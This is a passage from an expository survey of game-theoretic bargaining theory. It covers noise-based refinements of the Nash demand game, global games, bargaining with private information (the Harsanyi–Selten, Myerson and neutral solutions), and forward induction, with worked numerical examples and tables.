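| 0.1 | 72.8 | 39.7 | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 67.3 | 34.0 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 66.7 | 33.4 | 0.999 |

This smoothing also eliminates the equilibrium in which both players demand everything. Since h is never exactly zero, either player can gain by asking for less.

Nash's own argument was partly informal. Van Damme made it precise in 1987, using a concept that Duman and Trockel restate. An equilibrium of the demand game is H-essential if the smoothed games have equilibria that approach it however the smoothing shrinks to zero within a broad class of functions. The Nash split is H-essential. The demands that maximize u₁u₂h are an equilibrium of the smoothed game, because any change in player 1's demand that raised u₁h would also raise u₁u₂h, which is impossible at the maximum, and the same is true of player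 2. As the smoothing vanishes, these demands approach the feasible pair with the largest u₁u₂, which is the Nash split. No other split is H-essential, because the function in the table leaves only one equilibrium and it approaches the Nash split.

Luce and Raiffa wrote of Nash's argument that "we fail to see why it is relevant". If the players know exactly how much there is to divide, it isn't clear why they should act as if they didn't. One can reply that nobody knows anything exactly, and that a prediction that holds only under perfect certainty is of little use. But this reply works only if Nash's result holds for every plausible kind of uncertainty.

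### Smoothing that selects other splits

Duman and Trockel noticed that nobody had checked whether the other equilibria were stable under similar tests. They changed the smoothed game so that player 1's demand succeeds with probability h raised to the power 1/(2w), and player 2's with probability h raised to the power 1/(2(1 − w)), where w is between 0 and 1. Nash's version is the case w = 1/2. For any other w, the same proof shows that the only stable equilibrium is the generalized Nash solution with weight w for player 1.

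If w is 1/3 and h is 0.9, player 1's probability of success is 0.85 and player 2's is 0.92. As the demands grow, player 1's probability also falls twice as fast in percentage terms, so player 1 is more cautious. In the running example, the players now approach an equal split. Every efficient split that gives both players something is the stable split for exactly one value of w.

This refutes the idea that the Nash split is stable in a way the other splits are not. Some versions are more natural than others, though. If h is the chance that there are enough units to meet both demands, either both players get what they asked for or neither does, so their chances can differ only if they disagree about the odds. A defender of Nash could argue that two rational players with the same information would not disagree. That may be a reasonable assumption about the players, but it plays the same role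 as Nash's symmetry axiom.

### Errors in the demands

Luce and Raiffa's objection would be weaker if the noise had a familiar source. In 1991 Hans Carlsson proposed a model in which a buyer and a seller each name a price for an object, and random errors alter both prices. They trade if the buyer's final price is at least as high as the seller's. Carlsson concluded that an equilibrium of this game approaches the Nash split as the errors shrink.

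Van Essen (2014), in *A Simple Bargaining Model where Parties Make Errors*, found a gap in the proof. Carlsson assumed that the errors had a maximum size but used a single formula for each player's expected payoff. With bounded errors, different formulas are needed when trade is certain (the buyer's price is far enough above the seller's), impossible (it is far enough below) and uncertain (it is in between). Carlsson's derivatives also omitted the terms that arise because the range of possible final prices moves with the price a player chooses. The published argument therefore doesn't establish its conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true. An earlier sketch by the economist Ken Binmore avoids the problem by allowing errors of any size.

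Van Essen then solved a simpler model, in which the object is worth nothing to the seller and, say, 100 to the buyer. An intermediary misreports the bid and the asking price, each by a random amount, with all errors up to some maximum equally likely. Van Essen suggests that rounding rules or bugs in an online trading program could cause such errors. If the reported prices allow a trade, the buyer pays the reported bid and the seller receives the reported asking price.

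Trade is possible in only one equilibrium. With errors of up to 5, the seller asks for 46 and the buyer bids 54, and trade fails about 2 per cent of the time. With errors of up to 1, the prices are 49 and 51. Each player leaves a margin for error, whereas players in Nash's smoothed game ask for slightly more than is certain to be available. Both the margin and the excess shrink to zero as the noise does.

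Errors of this kind do not remove the bad equilibria. If the maximum error is 5, the seller can ask for 105 or more while the buyer bids −5 or less. Neither can then make a profitable trade by changing only their own price. Such equilibria exist however small the errors are, so excluding them requires a further argument, such as payoff dominance.

The model also can't be used to tell the main bargaining solutions apart, because both players are risk-neutral and so the Nash split, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and the equal split are all 50:50. There is still some reason to expect the Nash split in more general cases. When errors are small, the chance of trade depends almost entirely on the gap between the two prices. An error by either player can prevent the trade, so both face the same risk of losing it, as in Nash's smoothed game.

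### Uncertainty about the other player's demand

The players may instead be slightly unsure of each other's plans but make no errors. Andersson, Argenton and Weibull (2010), in *Robustness to Strategic Uncertainty*, assume that each player treats the other's demand as the actual demand plus random noise. Both players choose their best demands given these beliefs, and the noise then shrinks to zero. A split is robust if the demands approach it for at least one pair of noise distributions, and strictly robust if they approach it for every pair.

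For a risk-neutral player, the best demand equals the probability of success divided by the rate at which that probability falls as the demand rises. Suppose two such players divide 100 units, and each player's uncertainty follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 unit. Each demands 48.8 units, leaving 2.4 unclaimed. If player 1's standard deviation is 3 units and player 2's is still 1, player 1 demands 9.1 units and player 2 demands 88.2.

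Player 1 needs a wide safety margin because player 2's demand is hard to predict. Player 2 is more confident and claims most of this margin, so player 1 lowers its demand further. As the noise shrinks toward zero, with player 1 remaining three times as uncertain as player 2, player 2's share rises toward the whole 100 units.

Players who are equally uncertain in this sense can also reach an unequal split. Andersson and colleagues give an example with noise from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. If player 1's belief about player 2's demand is higher by 1.1 times the scale of the noise, player 2 gets three times as much as player 1. As the noise shrinks, this bias approaches zero, but the split stays at 25:75. Every efficient split is therefore robust to some kind of uncertainty, but none is strictly robust.

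The same test narrows down the equilibria much further in the 2010 paper's model of price competition. Two identical firms each choose a price and must serve every customer who comes to them. In one example, every price from 1/11 to 3/13 is an equilibrium if both firms choose it, but only 1/6 is robust, and strictly so. Above 1/6, a firm would gain from being the only seller, so it tries to price slightly below its rival. Below 1/6, it tries to price slightly above its rival, because it would lose money if it had to serve the whole market. These incentives push both firms towards the same price, whatever the noise. In bargaining, by contrast, both players want a safety margin, and the rules don't determine whose should be larger.

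Argenton, Andersson and Weibull (2018), in *Robustness to strategic uncertainty in the Nash demand game*, found that symmetric uncertainty leads to the Nash split. In the running example, players who are equally uncertain about how many units the other will demand approach a 66.7:33.3 split. Asymmetric uncertainty leads to a generalized Nash solution, which gives the less uncertain party the larger share.

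This may help explain why confident bargainers do well, but it doesn't help players much in deciding what to demand. Andersson and colleagues deliberately leave open what the players ought to believe. Equal uncertainty also requires a common unit of measurement, which players dividing money have but two governments exchanging a tariff cut for a fishing quota may not.

### Noisy observation of the payoffs

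Carlsson and van Damme studied global games, in which players initially consider a wide range of payoffs possible and each then observes the actual payoffs with a small private error. Van Damme illustrates this with a stag hunt in which the value of hunting hare depends on an unknown number x.

| | Player 2 hunts stag | Player 2 hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, x + 1 |
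| Player 1 hunts hare | x + 1, 0 | x, x |

Whatever the other player does, hunting stag is better if x is below 0, and hunting hare is better if x is above 3. If x is between 0 and 3 and the players know it exactly, the game has two strict equilibria.

Now suppose that all values of x from −1 to 4 are equally likely and that each player observes x with a small error. Let p be the probability that the other player hunts stag. On average, hunting stag is worth 4p and hunting hare is worth x + p, so hare is better if x is above 3p.

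1. A player who observes more than 3 hunts hare, since p cannot be more than 1.
2. Consider a player who observes exactly 3. The other player's observation is equally likely to be higher or lower, and if it is higher, they will hunt hare. So p is at most 1/2, and hare is better for any x above 1.5. Since 3 is well above 1.5, a player who observes slightly less than 3 should hunt hare too.
3. This gives a lower cut-off, to which the same argument applies. If all errors up to 0.1 are equally likely, the cut-off falls from 3 to 2.86, then to 2.74 and 2.64, and eventually approaches 1.5.
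4. The argument also works upwards from 0. A player who observes exactly 0 knows that p is at least 1/2, so stag is better. Repeating this step extends stag to every observation below 1.5.

Each player therefore hunts stag after observing less than 1.5 and hare after observing more. These choices are risk-dominant because a player who deviates alone loses 3 − x at the stag equilibrium and x at the hare equilibrium, and the two losses are equal when x is 1.5. In the original stag hunt x is 2, so both players hunt hare. The argument requires only that players eliminate choices that cannot be best, not that they play an equilibrium.

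Even errors this small can affect what the players do. Suppose both players observe 2 and know that errors never exceed 0.01. Both are certain they would do better by hunting stag together, and each is certain the other knows this. But their observations can differ by up to 0.02, so after about 50 steps of "player 1 thinks that player 2 thinks", they can't rule out an observation above 3, and what they would do there affects what they do at 2. In *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) admit that Rousseau, who described the original stag hunt, credited the hunters with much less rationality than this reasoning requires.

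With two players and two actions, this result holds for a wide range of error distributions and initial beliefs, as long as the players think that each action might be better whatever the other player does. It therefore gives risk dominance a better foundation than assuming that all degrees of confidence are equally likely. (Risk-dominant equilibria also tend to survive in populations where occasional mutations disturb habits.) In a unanimity game with only two possible splits, the same kind of noise would favour the split with the larger Nash product. But the proof does not cover a choice among 99 splits, and van Damme and Carlsson left open how far the method extends.

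### More than two players

The global game and risk dominance no longer agree in larger groups. In the earlier stag hunt, now with n hunters instead of three, each hunter gets 1 from hunting stag only if all of them do, and x from hunting hare. Van Damme and Carlsson compare the global game with risk dominance, Güth and Kalkofen's resistance measure and a later theory by Güth, in which each hunter in any pair assumes that everyone outside the pair will do whatever the other member does. The table gives the value of x below which each method selects stag.

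| Number of hunters | Global game | Risk dominance | Resistance | Güth's later theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.002 | 0.50 |

The methods differ in what a hunter believes about the others as a group. Under risk dominance, the others choose independently, so they all hunt stag with probability (1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹. In the global game, a hunter at the cut-off can catch a stag only if all the others have observed a lower value of x. If the errors are independent and from the same distribution, this hunter's observation is equally likely to have any rank among the n observations, so it is the highest with probability 1/n.

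The global game has the advantage of deriving these beliefs from an explicit source of uncertainty, but which equilibria survive also depends on what that source is. Van Damme and Carlsson also consider hunters who each have a small, independent chance of coming across a hare worth more than a share of the stag. Suppose there are two hunters, this chance is 5 per cent, and the value of hunting hare, x, is otherwise 0.9. If the other hunter will hunt stag unless such a hare appears, stag succeeds with probability 0.95 and is the better choice. If the other hunter will always hunt hare, hare is better. Both equilibria therefore survive, although the global game would select hare for any x above 0.5.

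In this version, one hunter's observation reveals nothing about the other's, so there is no chain of inferences from one observation to the next. Harsanyi showed in 1973 that independent noise in the payoffs can support every equilibrium of almost any game. Van Damme and Carlsson conclude that one can't say in the abstract which kind of noise is appropriate. Two firms estimating the value of the same oil field will probably make errors about a common quantity, as in the global game. If each firm is uncertain only about the other's separate costs, independent noise may be the better model.

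### The cost of backing down

Global games can also help explain what happens after two bargainers make incompatible demands. Schelling argued that bargainers try to commit themselves to high demands and that talks can break down when both succeed. In *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta 2011), players first name their demands. If these are incompatible, each player can either insist or back down and accept what the other offered. Backing down has a cost that neither player knew when making the demands.

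Suppose two risk-neutral players demand 80 and 60 of 100 units, and both face the same cost of k units. If both back down, each gets the other's offer plus half of what remains, minus k.

| | Player 2 backs down | Player 2 insists |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 backs down | 60 − k, 40 − k | 40 − k, 60 |
| Player 1 insists | 80, 20 − k | 0, 0 |

When k is below 20, there is one equilibrium in which only player 1 backs down and another in which only player 2 does. If k can only be zero or more than 100, the choice between them can be arbitrary. For example, both players may expect player 2 to back down whenever k is zero, whatever the demands were. Player 1 then does best to demand everything. Player 2 gets nothing whatever it demands, so demanding everything is a best response for player 2 too. With both demanding everything, the talks break down whenever k is more than 100.

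Dutta instead lets the cost k take any value from zero to more than the whole total, and has both players observe it with a small error before deciding whether to insist. This is a global game, so the players choose the risk-dominant equilibrium. The product of the deviation losses is (40 − k)(20 + k) if player 1 backs down and (20 − k)(20 + k) if player 2 does. The first is always larger, so player 1, the greedier player, backs down. If k is between 20 and 40, player 2 would never back down, so player 1 does. If k is above 40, both insist and get nothing.

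Player 1 therefore gets at most 40 − k after demanding 80, but could have had 40 for certain by demanding 40. Equal demands that add up to more than 100 are also unstable, because a player who asks for slightly less can make the other back down. Dutta shows that disagreement never occurs when the errors are small enough and the players do not randomize their demands. The same is true when the players' costs are independent, as long as high costs are sufficiently likely.

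This rules out breakdown but does not select a single division. Suppose the cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to just over 100. At an 80:20 split, player 2 could demand 50 instead. As the greedier player, player 1 would then back down whenever the cost was below 50. Player 2 would get about 25 units on average, which is more than 20, so 80:20 is not an equilibrium. But no such deviation is worth more than 25, so every split between roughly 25:75 and 75:25 remains an equilibrium. The noise determines who backs down after a clash, but the players still have to coordinate on their demands.

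### Choosing the noise to get the answer

In 2007 Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz proved a general result about rationalizable actions, which shows how much the choice of noise can matter. An action is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about the other player that is consistent with the other being rational, expecting the first player to be rational, and so on. Both actions in the stag hunt are rationalizable. Every demand from 1 to 99 is also rationalizable in the demand game with whole units, because each is part of an equilibrium.

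Weinstein and Yildiz showed that a slight change in the players' beliefs about the payoffs can make any rationalizable action the only rationalizable one. The theorem requires that, for each action, the players can imagine payoffs that would make it the best choice whatever the others did. The global game meets this condition because x can be below 0 or above 3.

A chain of beliefs can make hunting stag the only rationalizable action when x is 2. Suppose player 1 knows that x is 2 but believes that player 2 thinks x is negative. Player 2 would then hunt stag, so player 1 should too. Now suppose player 2 also knows that x is 2 but believes that player 1 has the beliefs just described. Player 2 should then hunt stag as well. After 100 steps, the player knows that x is 2, is sure that the other knows it, is sure that the other is sure of it, and so on for almost 100 levels, yet can still only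 rationalize hunting stag. If the chain instead starts with a player who thinks x is above 3, the only rationalizable action is to hunt hare.

The same method works in bargaining, where the chain's starting point determines the division, however long the chain is. If the chain starts with a player 2 who demands 20 units whatever player 1 does, player 1 demands 80, the next player 2 demands 20, and so on. A chain that starts with a demand for 50 leads to an equal split.

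The global game, like these chains, relies on distant steps, about 50 when x is 2 and the errors are at most 0.01. It is therefore a weak defence of global games to object that two players in a chain are not similar if they act differently, even if their beliefs differ only at the hundredth step. A better defence is that people often estimate the same quantity with separate errors, whereas the beliefs in these chains are contrived. Whether the parties to a particular negotiation form estimates this way is a question of fact, and the answer can change which split the noise selects.

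## Bargaining with private information

In the models of noise, the players' uncertainty was small and shrank to zero, but in many negotiations it stays large. For example, an employer may not know how long a union could afford to strike. Each side then has a reason to overstate how well it would do without an agreement, and the other side can't check. This creates new equilibria and can make some breakdowns unavoidable.

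### Types, priors and incentive compatibility

Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, developed a theory of games in which players are unsure of each other's payoffs or other important facts. In the standard version, a player's type represents their private information, and a prior gives the probability of each combination of types. Most of the theory assumes that both players share the same prior.

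Suppose two risk-neutral players divide 100 units. If the talks fail, player 2 gets nothing, while player 1 gets 80 if strong and nothing if weak. Only player 1 knows which type they are, and the prior probability that they are strong is 10 per cent. Both players can always gain from agreement, since even a strong player 1 would prefer a 90:10 split to disagreement.

If player 1's type were public, the Nash split would be 50:50 with a weak player 1 and 90:10 with a strong one. But when the type is private, a weak player 1 would claim to be strong. Economists study this problem using mechanisms, which are rules that turn the players' reports about their types into an outcome, possibly by lottery. A mechanism is incentive compatible if each type does best by reporting honestly when the other player does too. By the revelation principle, for any equilibrium of any bargaining game, some incentive-compatible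 mechanism produces the same outcomes. This greatly simplifies the search for the best mechanism (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007).

If the players in the example always agree, player 1's expected share must be the same for both types, because otherwise one type would imitate the other. A strong player 1 won't accept less than 80, so player 2 gets at most 20, even though player 1 is usually weak. Player 2 can get more only if the talks sometimes fail when player 1 claims to be strong. The risk of failure deters lying because a weak player 1 loses more than a strong one when talks fail.

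*Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (van Damme and Lang, 2022) proves a general version of this result. Suppose only the disagreement payoffs are private, agreement always benefits both players, and every combination of types is possible. If the efficient agreements form a straight line, as they do here, an efficient mechanism can't make a player's expected payoff depend on their type. This holds even if the players' types are strongly correlated.

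In one example, two players decide who gets an indivisible dollar, and each gets 25 cents if they fail to agree. If their attitudes to risk are known, all the standard solutions give the more risk-averse player a better chance of winning the dollar, because the certain 25 cents is a relatively good alternative for that player. If these attitudes are private but it is certain that both players prefer an even lottery for the dollar to disagreement, that lottery is the only efficient mechanism that treats them alike. Improving one's alternative to a deal, as negotiation manuals advise, may have no effect if the other side can't verify the improvement.

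### More equilibria and unavoidable breakdowns

In the example, the unanimity game has two families of equilibria. In one, both types of player 1 agree with player 2 on any split that gives player 1 more than 80. In the other, the weak type agrees with player 2 on a split that gives player 1 less than 80, while the strong type holds out. The players therefore have to coordinate on which types will agree as well as on the division.

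Games with several rounds have a further source of equilibria. If player 1 makes an unexpected demand, player 2 has to infer player 1's type. Player 2 may conclude that player 1 is weak and refuse the demand, which discourages player 1 from making it. De Clippel, Fanning and Rozen (2019), in *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information*, note that this freedom to assume the worst about an opponent can make the set of equilibria too large to give any useful prediction.

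In the example, a mechanism could avoid breakdown only by giving player 1 at least 80 units. In other cases, no mechanism can avoid it. Suppose each player is strong with probability 0.1 and weak otherwise, independently of the other. A strong player has a disagreement payoff of 60, and a weak player has one of 0. Agreement can benefit both players unless both are strong. If a mechanism treats the players alike and always reaches agreement when both can benefit, two weak players get 50 each on average, and a strong player gets at least 60 when facing a weak one.

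A weak player who reports honestly then expects at most 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 40 = 49. By claiming to be strong, the same player expects at least 0.9 × 60 = 54. So the weak player does better by lying, and the mechanism fails. Favouring one player doesn't help, since it makes the other even more likely to lie.

In a classic 1983 result, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation of an object, efficient trade is impossible unless an outsider covers some of the losses. *Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations* (2023) recounts this result and extends it beyond Bayesian Nash equilibrium to a wider class of theories about how people play. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey and Ramsay, 2010), disagreement leads to a costly war. Under weak conditions, no game with voluntary agreements has an equilibrium in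 which the chance of war is zero. Uncertainty about the other side's strength is a greater obstacle to peace than uncertainty about its costs.

### Harsanyi and Selten's generalized Nash product

Harsanyi and Selten (1972), in *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information*, proposed the first general solution to these problems. For each type of each player, take the expected gain over disagreement and raise it to the power of that type's probability. The solution maximizes the product of all these terms:

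generalized Nash product = (gain of type 1)^(probability of type 1) × (gain of type 2)^(probability of type 2) × …

The probabilities sum to 1 for each player. If each player has only one type, the formula reduces to the ordinary Nash product.

An appendix to *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) sets out the axioms. They include versions of Nash's four, with symmetry now applying to types as well as players, and a requirement that no type do worse than under disagreement. Two more axioms deal with the probabilities:

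- Splitting types: dividing a type into two identical types, which share its probability, does not change anyone's payoff.
- Mixing probabilities: if two problems differ only in their probabilities and have the same solution, any weighted average of those probabilities also leads to that solution.

The first of these explains the exponents. If we split a type with probability 0.9 into two types with probability 0.45 each, their two terms multiply to give the original one, so the product stays the same.

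Harsanyi and Selten maximized the product over the equilibria of a particular bargaining game and over lotteries between them. We can apply the same idea to the unanimity game in the example, where the product is (weak gain)^0.9 × (strong gain)^0.1 × (player 2's gain).

| Arrangement | Weak player 1 gains | Strong player 1 gains | Player 2 gains | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both types agree on 90:10 | 90 | 10 | 10 | 722 |
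| Both types agree on 85:15 | 85 | 5 | 15 | 960 |
| Weak type agrees on 50:50, strong type holds out | 50 | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Coin toss decides who gets everything, but a strong player 1 walks away if they lose | 50 | 10 | 45 | 1,915 |

The coin toss has the largest product of any lottery over these equilibria. Under the 1972 criterion, the talks therefore fail 5 per cent of the time, even though the players could always agree on 85:15. Ruling out breakdown would take too much from player 2, who would have to give a weak player 1, as well as a strong one, at least 80 units.

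Van Damme and Lang question the axiom about splitting types. In one of their examples, the efficient agreements don't form a straight line and each player has three types, two of which can be identical in everything but name. An efficient mechanism can then make payoffs depend on type by using the names of the identical types to choose between outcomes. If we merge these two types, so that each player has only two, no efficient mechanism can do this. Splitting a type can therefore change what the players can achieve, so it isn't obvious that the solution should stay the same.

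### Holding out in the 1988 theory

*Analysis of a family of two-person bargaining games with incomplete information* (Harsanyi, 1980) computes the solution given by Harsanyi and Selten's general theory for games in which one player has two types and the other has one. The theory treats the two types as separate agents and looks for a risk-dominant equilibrium instead of using the generalized Nash product. Harsanyi and Selten later applied it to bargaining with private information on one side and on both.

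In the example, we can compare a 50:50 split, which only a weak player 1 accepts, with an 80:20 split, which gives player 1 the smallest share that a strong player 1 might accept.

1. A strong player 1 can safely name 80:20, because they still get 80 if the proposals don't match. Only the weak type and player 2 face a risk.
2. If everyone expects 80:20, a weak player 1 loses 80 by naming 50:50 instead, and player 2 loses 20. The product of these deviation losses is 1,600.
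3. If the weak type and player 2 expect 50:50, a weak player 1 loses 50 by naming 80:20. Player 2 expects 45 from naming 50:50, but would still get 20 from a strong player 1 by naming 80:20, which is worth 2 on average. Player 2's loss is therefore 43, and the product is 2,150.

So 50:50 risk-dominates 80:20 and every split that gives player 1 more than 80. It also has the largest Nash product among the splits that only a weak player 1 accepts, so the theory selects it. A strong player 1 holds out, and the talks fail 10 per cent of the time, although both players would gain from a 90:10 split. If the prior probability that player 1 is strong were 30 per cent, the second product would fall to 1,450, and 80:20 would risk-dominate 50:50.

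A weak player 1 gets 50 and player 2 gets 45 under both this outcome and the coin toss, but a strong player 1 gains 10 from the coin toss and nothing here. The 1988 theory leaves out the coin toss because it selects an equilibrium of the game as written, in which the players have no shared coin.

### Myerson's first step: every honest mechanism

The 1972 solution depends on which bargaining game's equilibria we consider. Myerson removed this dependence in *Incentive Compatibility and the Bargaining Problem* (1979). As de Clippel and colleagues explain, he pointed out that one could maximize the same product over the larger set of all incentive-compatible mechanisms.

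*Neutral public good mechanisms* (Kim 2022) uses Myerson's framework to study two players who must decide whether to pay for something that would benefit both. Suppose a road costs 100 and is worth 90 to player 2. Player 1 values it at 90 (the high type) with probability 0.9 and at 30 (the low type) otherwise, so the road is always worth more in total than it costs. Each player can pay any part of the cost, but neither can receive money for taking part.

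If we ignored incentives, the product would be largest when the road was always built, with the high type paying about 53 and the low type paying nothing. The high type would then claim to be the low type. An incentive-compatible mechanism must therefore either charge both types the same or sometimes leave the road unbuilt when player 1 reports a low value.

Let H, L and G be the expected gains of the high type, the low type and player 2. The high type values the road at 60 more than the low type does, so by lying they would get L plus 60 times the probability that the low type gets a road. Honesty requires H to be at least this large. When this constraint just holds and the high type always gets a road, the best that player 2 can do is:

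G = 72 − 0.867H − 0.133L

Maximizing H^0.9 × L^0.1 × G subject to this equation and the limits on payments gives H = 39.5, L = 13.2 and G = 36.0. The high type pays 50.5. The low type pays nothing, but gets a road only 44 per cent of the time.

### The neutral bargaining solution

A player who already knows their type may reveal it by proposing a mechanism. Suppose player 1 proposes always building the road and paying 25 themselves. Compared with the 1979 solution, this would raise the high type's gain from 39.5 to 65 and lower the low type's from 13.2 to 5, so player 2 can infer that player 1 is the high type and may then refuse to accept less than 50. The high type therefore does better to hide their preference. As Kim puts it, each player must keep up "an inscrutable facade" and propose a compromise between what they want and what they would have wanted as another type.

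Myerson (1984), in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information*, built this compromise into a new solution. The neutral bargaining solutions are the smallest set that satisfies three axioms:

- Probability invariance: only the products of probabilities and payoffs affect a player's decisions, so changing both in a way that leaves these products the same does not change the solution.
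- Extension: suppose adding options to a problem leads to a solution that gives no type more than some efficient mechanism in the original problem. That mechanism is then a solution of the original problem. This plays the role of Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- Random dictatorship: suppose each player has a clear best mechanism to impose if they could dictate the terms. If tossing a coin between these two mechanisms is efficient, given the need for honesty, the coin toss is a solution.

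The 1979 solution violates the first axiom, because its exponents depend on the probabilities alone.

In the road example, player 1 would dictate that player 2 pay 90 and player 1 pay 10. Player 2 would dictate that player 1 either pay 90 or have no road, and only the high type would pay. Demanding 90 is worth 0.9 × 80, or 72, to player 2, while demanding 30, which both types would pay, is worth only 20. A coin toss between the two dictators' mechanisms is efficient in the required sense, so it is a neutral solution. The high type then pays either 10 or 90, for an average of 50.

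| | Generalized product (1979) | Neutral solution (1984) |
|---|---|---|
| High type's average payment | 50.5 | 50 |
| Chance of a road for the low type | 44% | 50% |
| Low type's payment if the road is built | 0 | 10 |
| High type's expected gain | 39.5 | 40 |
| Low type's expected gain | 13.2 | 10 |
| Player 2's expected gain | 36.0 | 36.0 |

The two solutions differ mainly in how they treat the low type. The generalized product gives more weight to increases in small gains, so the low type pays nothing under that solution. This gives the high type a stronger incentive to lie, and the road must be built less often to offset it.

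### Virtual utility

Myerson also showed that a neutral solution is both efficient and equitable when we measure payoffs in virtual utility. In *Cooperative Games with Incomplete Information*, Myerson describes virtual utility as exaggerating the difference from "false types that jeopardize his true type". In the road example, the high type is tempted to imitate the low type, so we exaggerate how much the low type differs from the high type:

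low type's virtual utility = low type's utility + ⅓ × (low type's utility − high type's utility from the same outcome)

A free road gives the low type a utility of 30 and would give the high type 90, so its virtual value to the low type is 30 − 20, or 10. Payments affect both types equally, so their virtual value equals their real value. The high type's virtual utility equals their real utility because the low type does not want to imitate them.

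The factor of ⅓ reflects the constraint that the high type must have no incentive to pose as the low type. When player 1 is the low type, the road's virtual value equals its cost (10 + 90 = 100), so it can be built half the time under the neutral solution. The virtual surplus is then zero, and each player gets zero. When player 1 is the high type, the virtual surplus is 80, and each player gets 40. The neutral solution therefore splits the virtual surplus equally in both cases. The split is unequal under the 1979 solution, because player 2 pays 100 for a road worth 90 to player 2 whenever the low type gets one.

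A neutral solution always exists when the numbers of types and decisions are finite, but it may not be unique. Calculating one is also harder than calculating the 1979 solution, which only requires maximizing one product. The virtual utilities depend on which types are tempted to lie under the solution, and the solution depends on the virtual utilities, so we have to find both at once. The coin toss gives a shortcut only when each player has a clear best mechanism. *Reduced-Form Allocations with Complementarity* (2022) may make other cases easier, since it describes which expected outcomes are possible in two-person problems without side payments.

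The neutral solution can also be very sensitive to the prior. By Kim's formulas, if the probability of the high type in the road example is 0.25 or less, player 2 would dictate a price of 30 instead of 90. The neutral solution is then always to build the road, with player 1 paying 20. At a probability of 0.26, the high type pays 50 on average and the low type gets a road only half the time, so the chance of no road jumps from 0 to 37 per cent. The 1979 solution doesn't jump, and at 0.26 the players still always build the road, with player 1 paying about 21.

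One might avoid these difficulties by having the players choose a mechanism before they learn their types, when neither has anything to hide. Kim shows that this argument fails if there is any chance, however small, that a player already knows their type. The players could then reasonably choose any mechanism that isn't worse for every type than some other feasible one.

### Which solution would bargaining lead to?

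De Clippel and colleagues compare the two solutions in a case where the players' types become public before they carry out the agreement, so the agreement doesn't need to give them a reason to be honest. A laptop maker and a chip supplier bargain over future profits. Each will have either old or new technology, with equal probability, and knows only its own. The profit is $15 million if both have new technology and $9 million if the laptop has new components but an old chip. If the laptop has old components, the profit is $12 million with either chip. The laptop maker is risk-neutral, and the supplier's utility is the square root of its payment.

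With complete information, the Nash split gives the supplier a third of the profit. Applying this split to each outcome separately would be inefficient because the risk-averse supplier would be exposed to uncertainty about the laptop maker's components. Both solutions remove this risk but pay the supplier different amounts.

| | Supplier with old chip | Supplier with new chip |
|---|---|---|
| Nash split of each outcome | $3m or $4m | $4m or $5m |
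| Harsanyi–Selten (1972) | $4m | $4m |
| Myerson (1984), adapted to verifiable types | $3.5m | $4.5m |

Myerson's solution gives each type of supplier a third of the average profit that its chip generates. The generalized product does not account for differences in profit between the types' chips, because the laptop maker cares only about the average payment and the formula gives a higher value when equally likely types gain equally.

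De Clippel and colleagues then study a bargaining game in which both parties propose contracts, and each decides privately whether to accept the other's terms or insist on its own. If both accept, a coin toss decides between the contracts. If only one insists, it usually gets its terms, but there is a small risk of breakdown. If both insist, the talks fail. This resembles Zeuthen's comparison of risks. With complete information, the game leads to the Nash split as the risk of breakdown after one party insists shrinks to zero. With private information, the game has equilibria in which the parties always agree and the outcome approaches an efficient contract. Under mild conditions, any such contract must be a Myerson solution. The 1972 solution is generally ruled out.

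This is the best support for Myerson's solution as a prediction, but it applies only to information that becomes verifiable. If the information never becomes verifiable, breakdown may be necessary to deter lying, and van Damme and Lang doubt that players would stick to such an arrangement. In the first example, a strong player 1 walks away after losing the coin toss. Player 2 then knows that player 1 is strong, and would do better to offer 85 units than to get nothing. But if a weak player 1 foresees this offer, they will walk away too, and the threat of breakdown no longer deters lying.

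Van Damme and Lang conclude that neither solution is viable when the players can renegotiate, and that bargaining theory still has no good solution for such cases. They would require efficiency instead. In a symmetric problem where the efficient agreements form a straight line, efficiency and equal treatment are enough to select an even split. In the example with a strong and a weak type, efficiency requires only that both types get the same expected share. Any share from 80 to 100 meets this requirement, so the players still have to select one.

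## Forward induction and burning money

A bargainer's moves can reveal private information, such as how long they could hold out. They can also reveal what the bargainer plans to do next, even when everyone knows all the payoffs. Forward induction means treating an earlier move as part of a rational plan and inferring the rest of the plan from it.

The following battle of the sexes is a unanimity game in which the players can divide four units either 3:1 or 1:3.

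| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses A | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses B | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

### Turning down a sure payoff

Suppose player 1 can first choose between playing this game and taking an outside option, which gives player 1 a payoff of 2 and player 2 nothing. In one equilibrium, player 1 takes the option because both expect that they would otherwise choose B. Forward induction rules this out:

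1. Entering the game and choosing B gives player 1 at most 1, which is less than the option. A rational player 1 never does this.
2. If player 1 enters, player 2 should therefore expect A and choose A too.
3. Player 1 foresees this and enters, because 3 is better than 2.

If player 2 held the option instead, the same argument would lead both players to choose B. The argument works for any option worth between 1 and 3, so player 1 would still get 3 with an option worth 1.1. If the option were worth 0.9, player 1 might enter in the hope of getting 1, so player 2 couldn't infer player 1's plan from entry, and both equilibria would survive.

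### The Kohlberg–Mertens requirements

Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens developed this kind of reasoning in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria* (1986). As van Damme explains, they required four things of a solution:

- Existence: every game has a solution.
- Consistency with one-person decision theory: players avoid dominated strategies, and the solution depends only on the available strategies and their payoffs. Listing a lottery over existing strategies as a separate strategy changes nothing, since players could always randomize.
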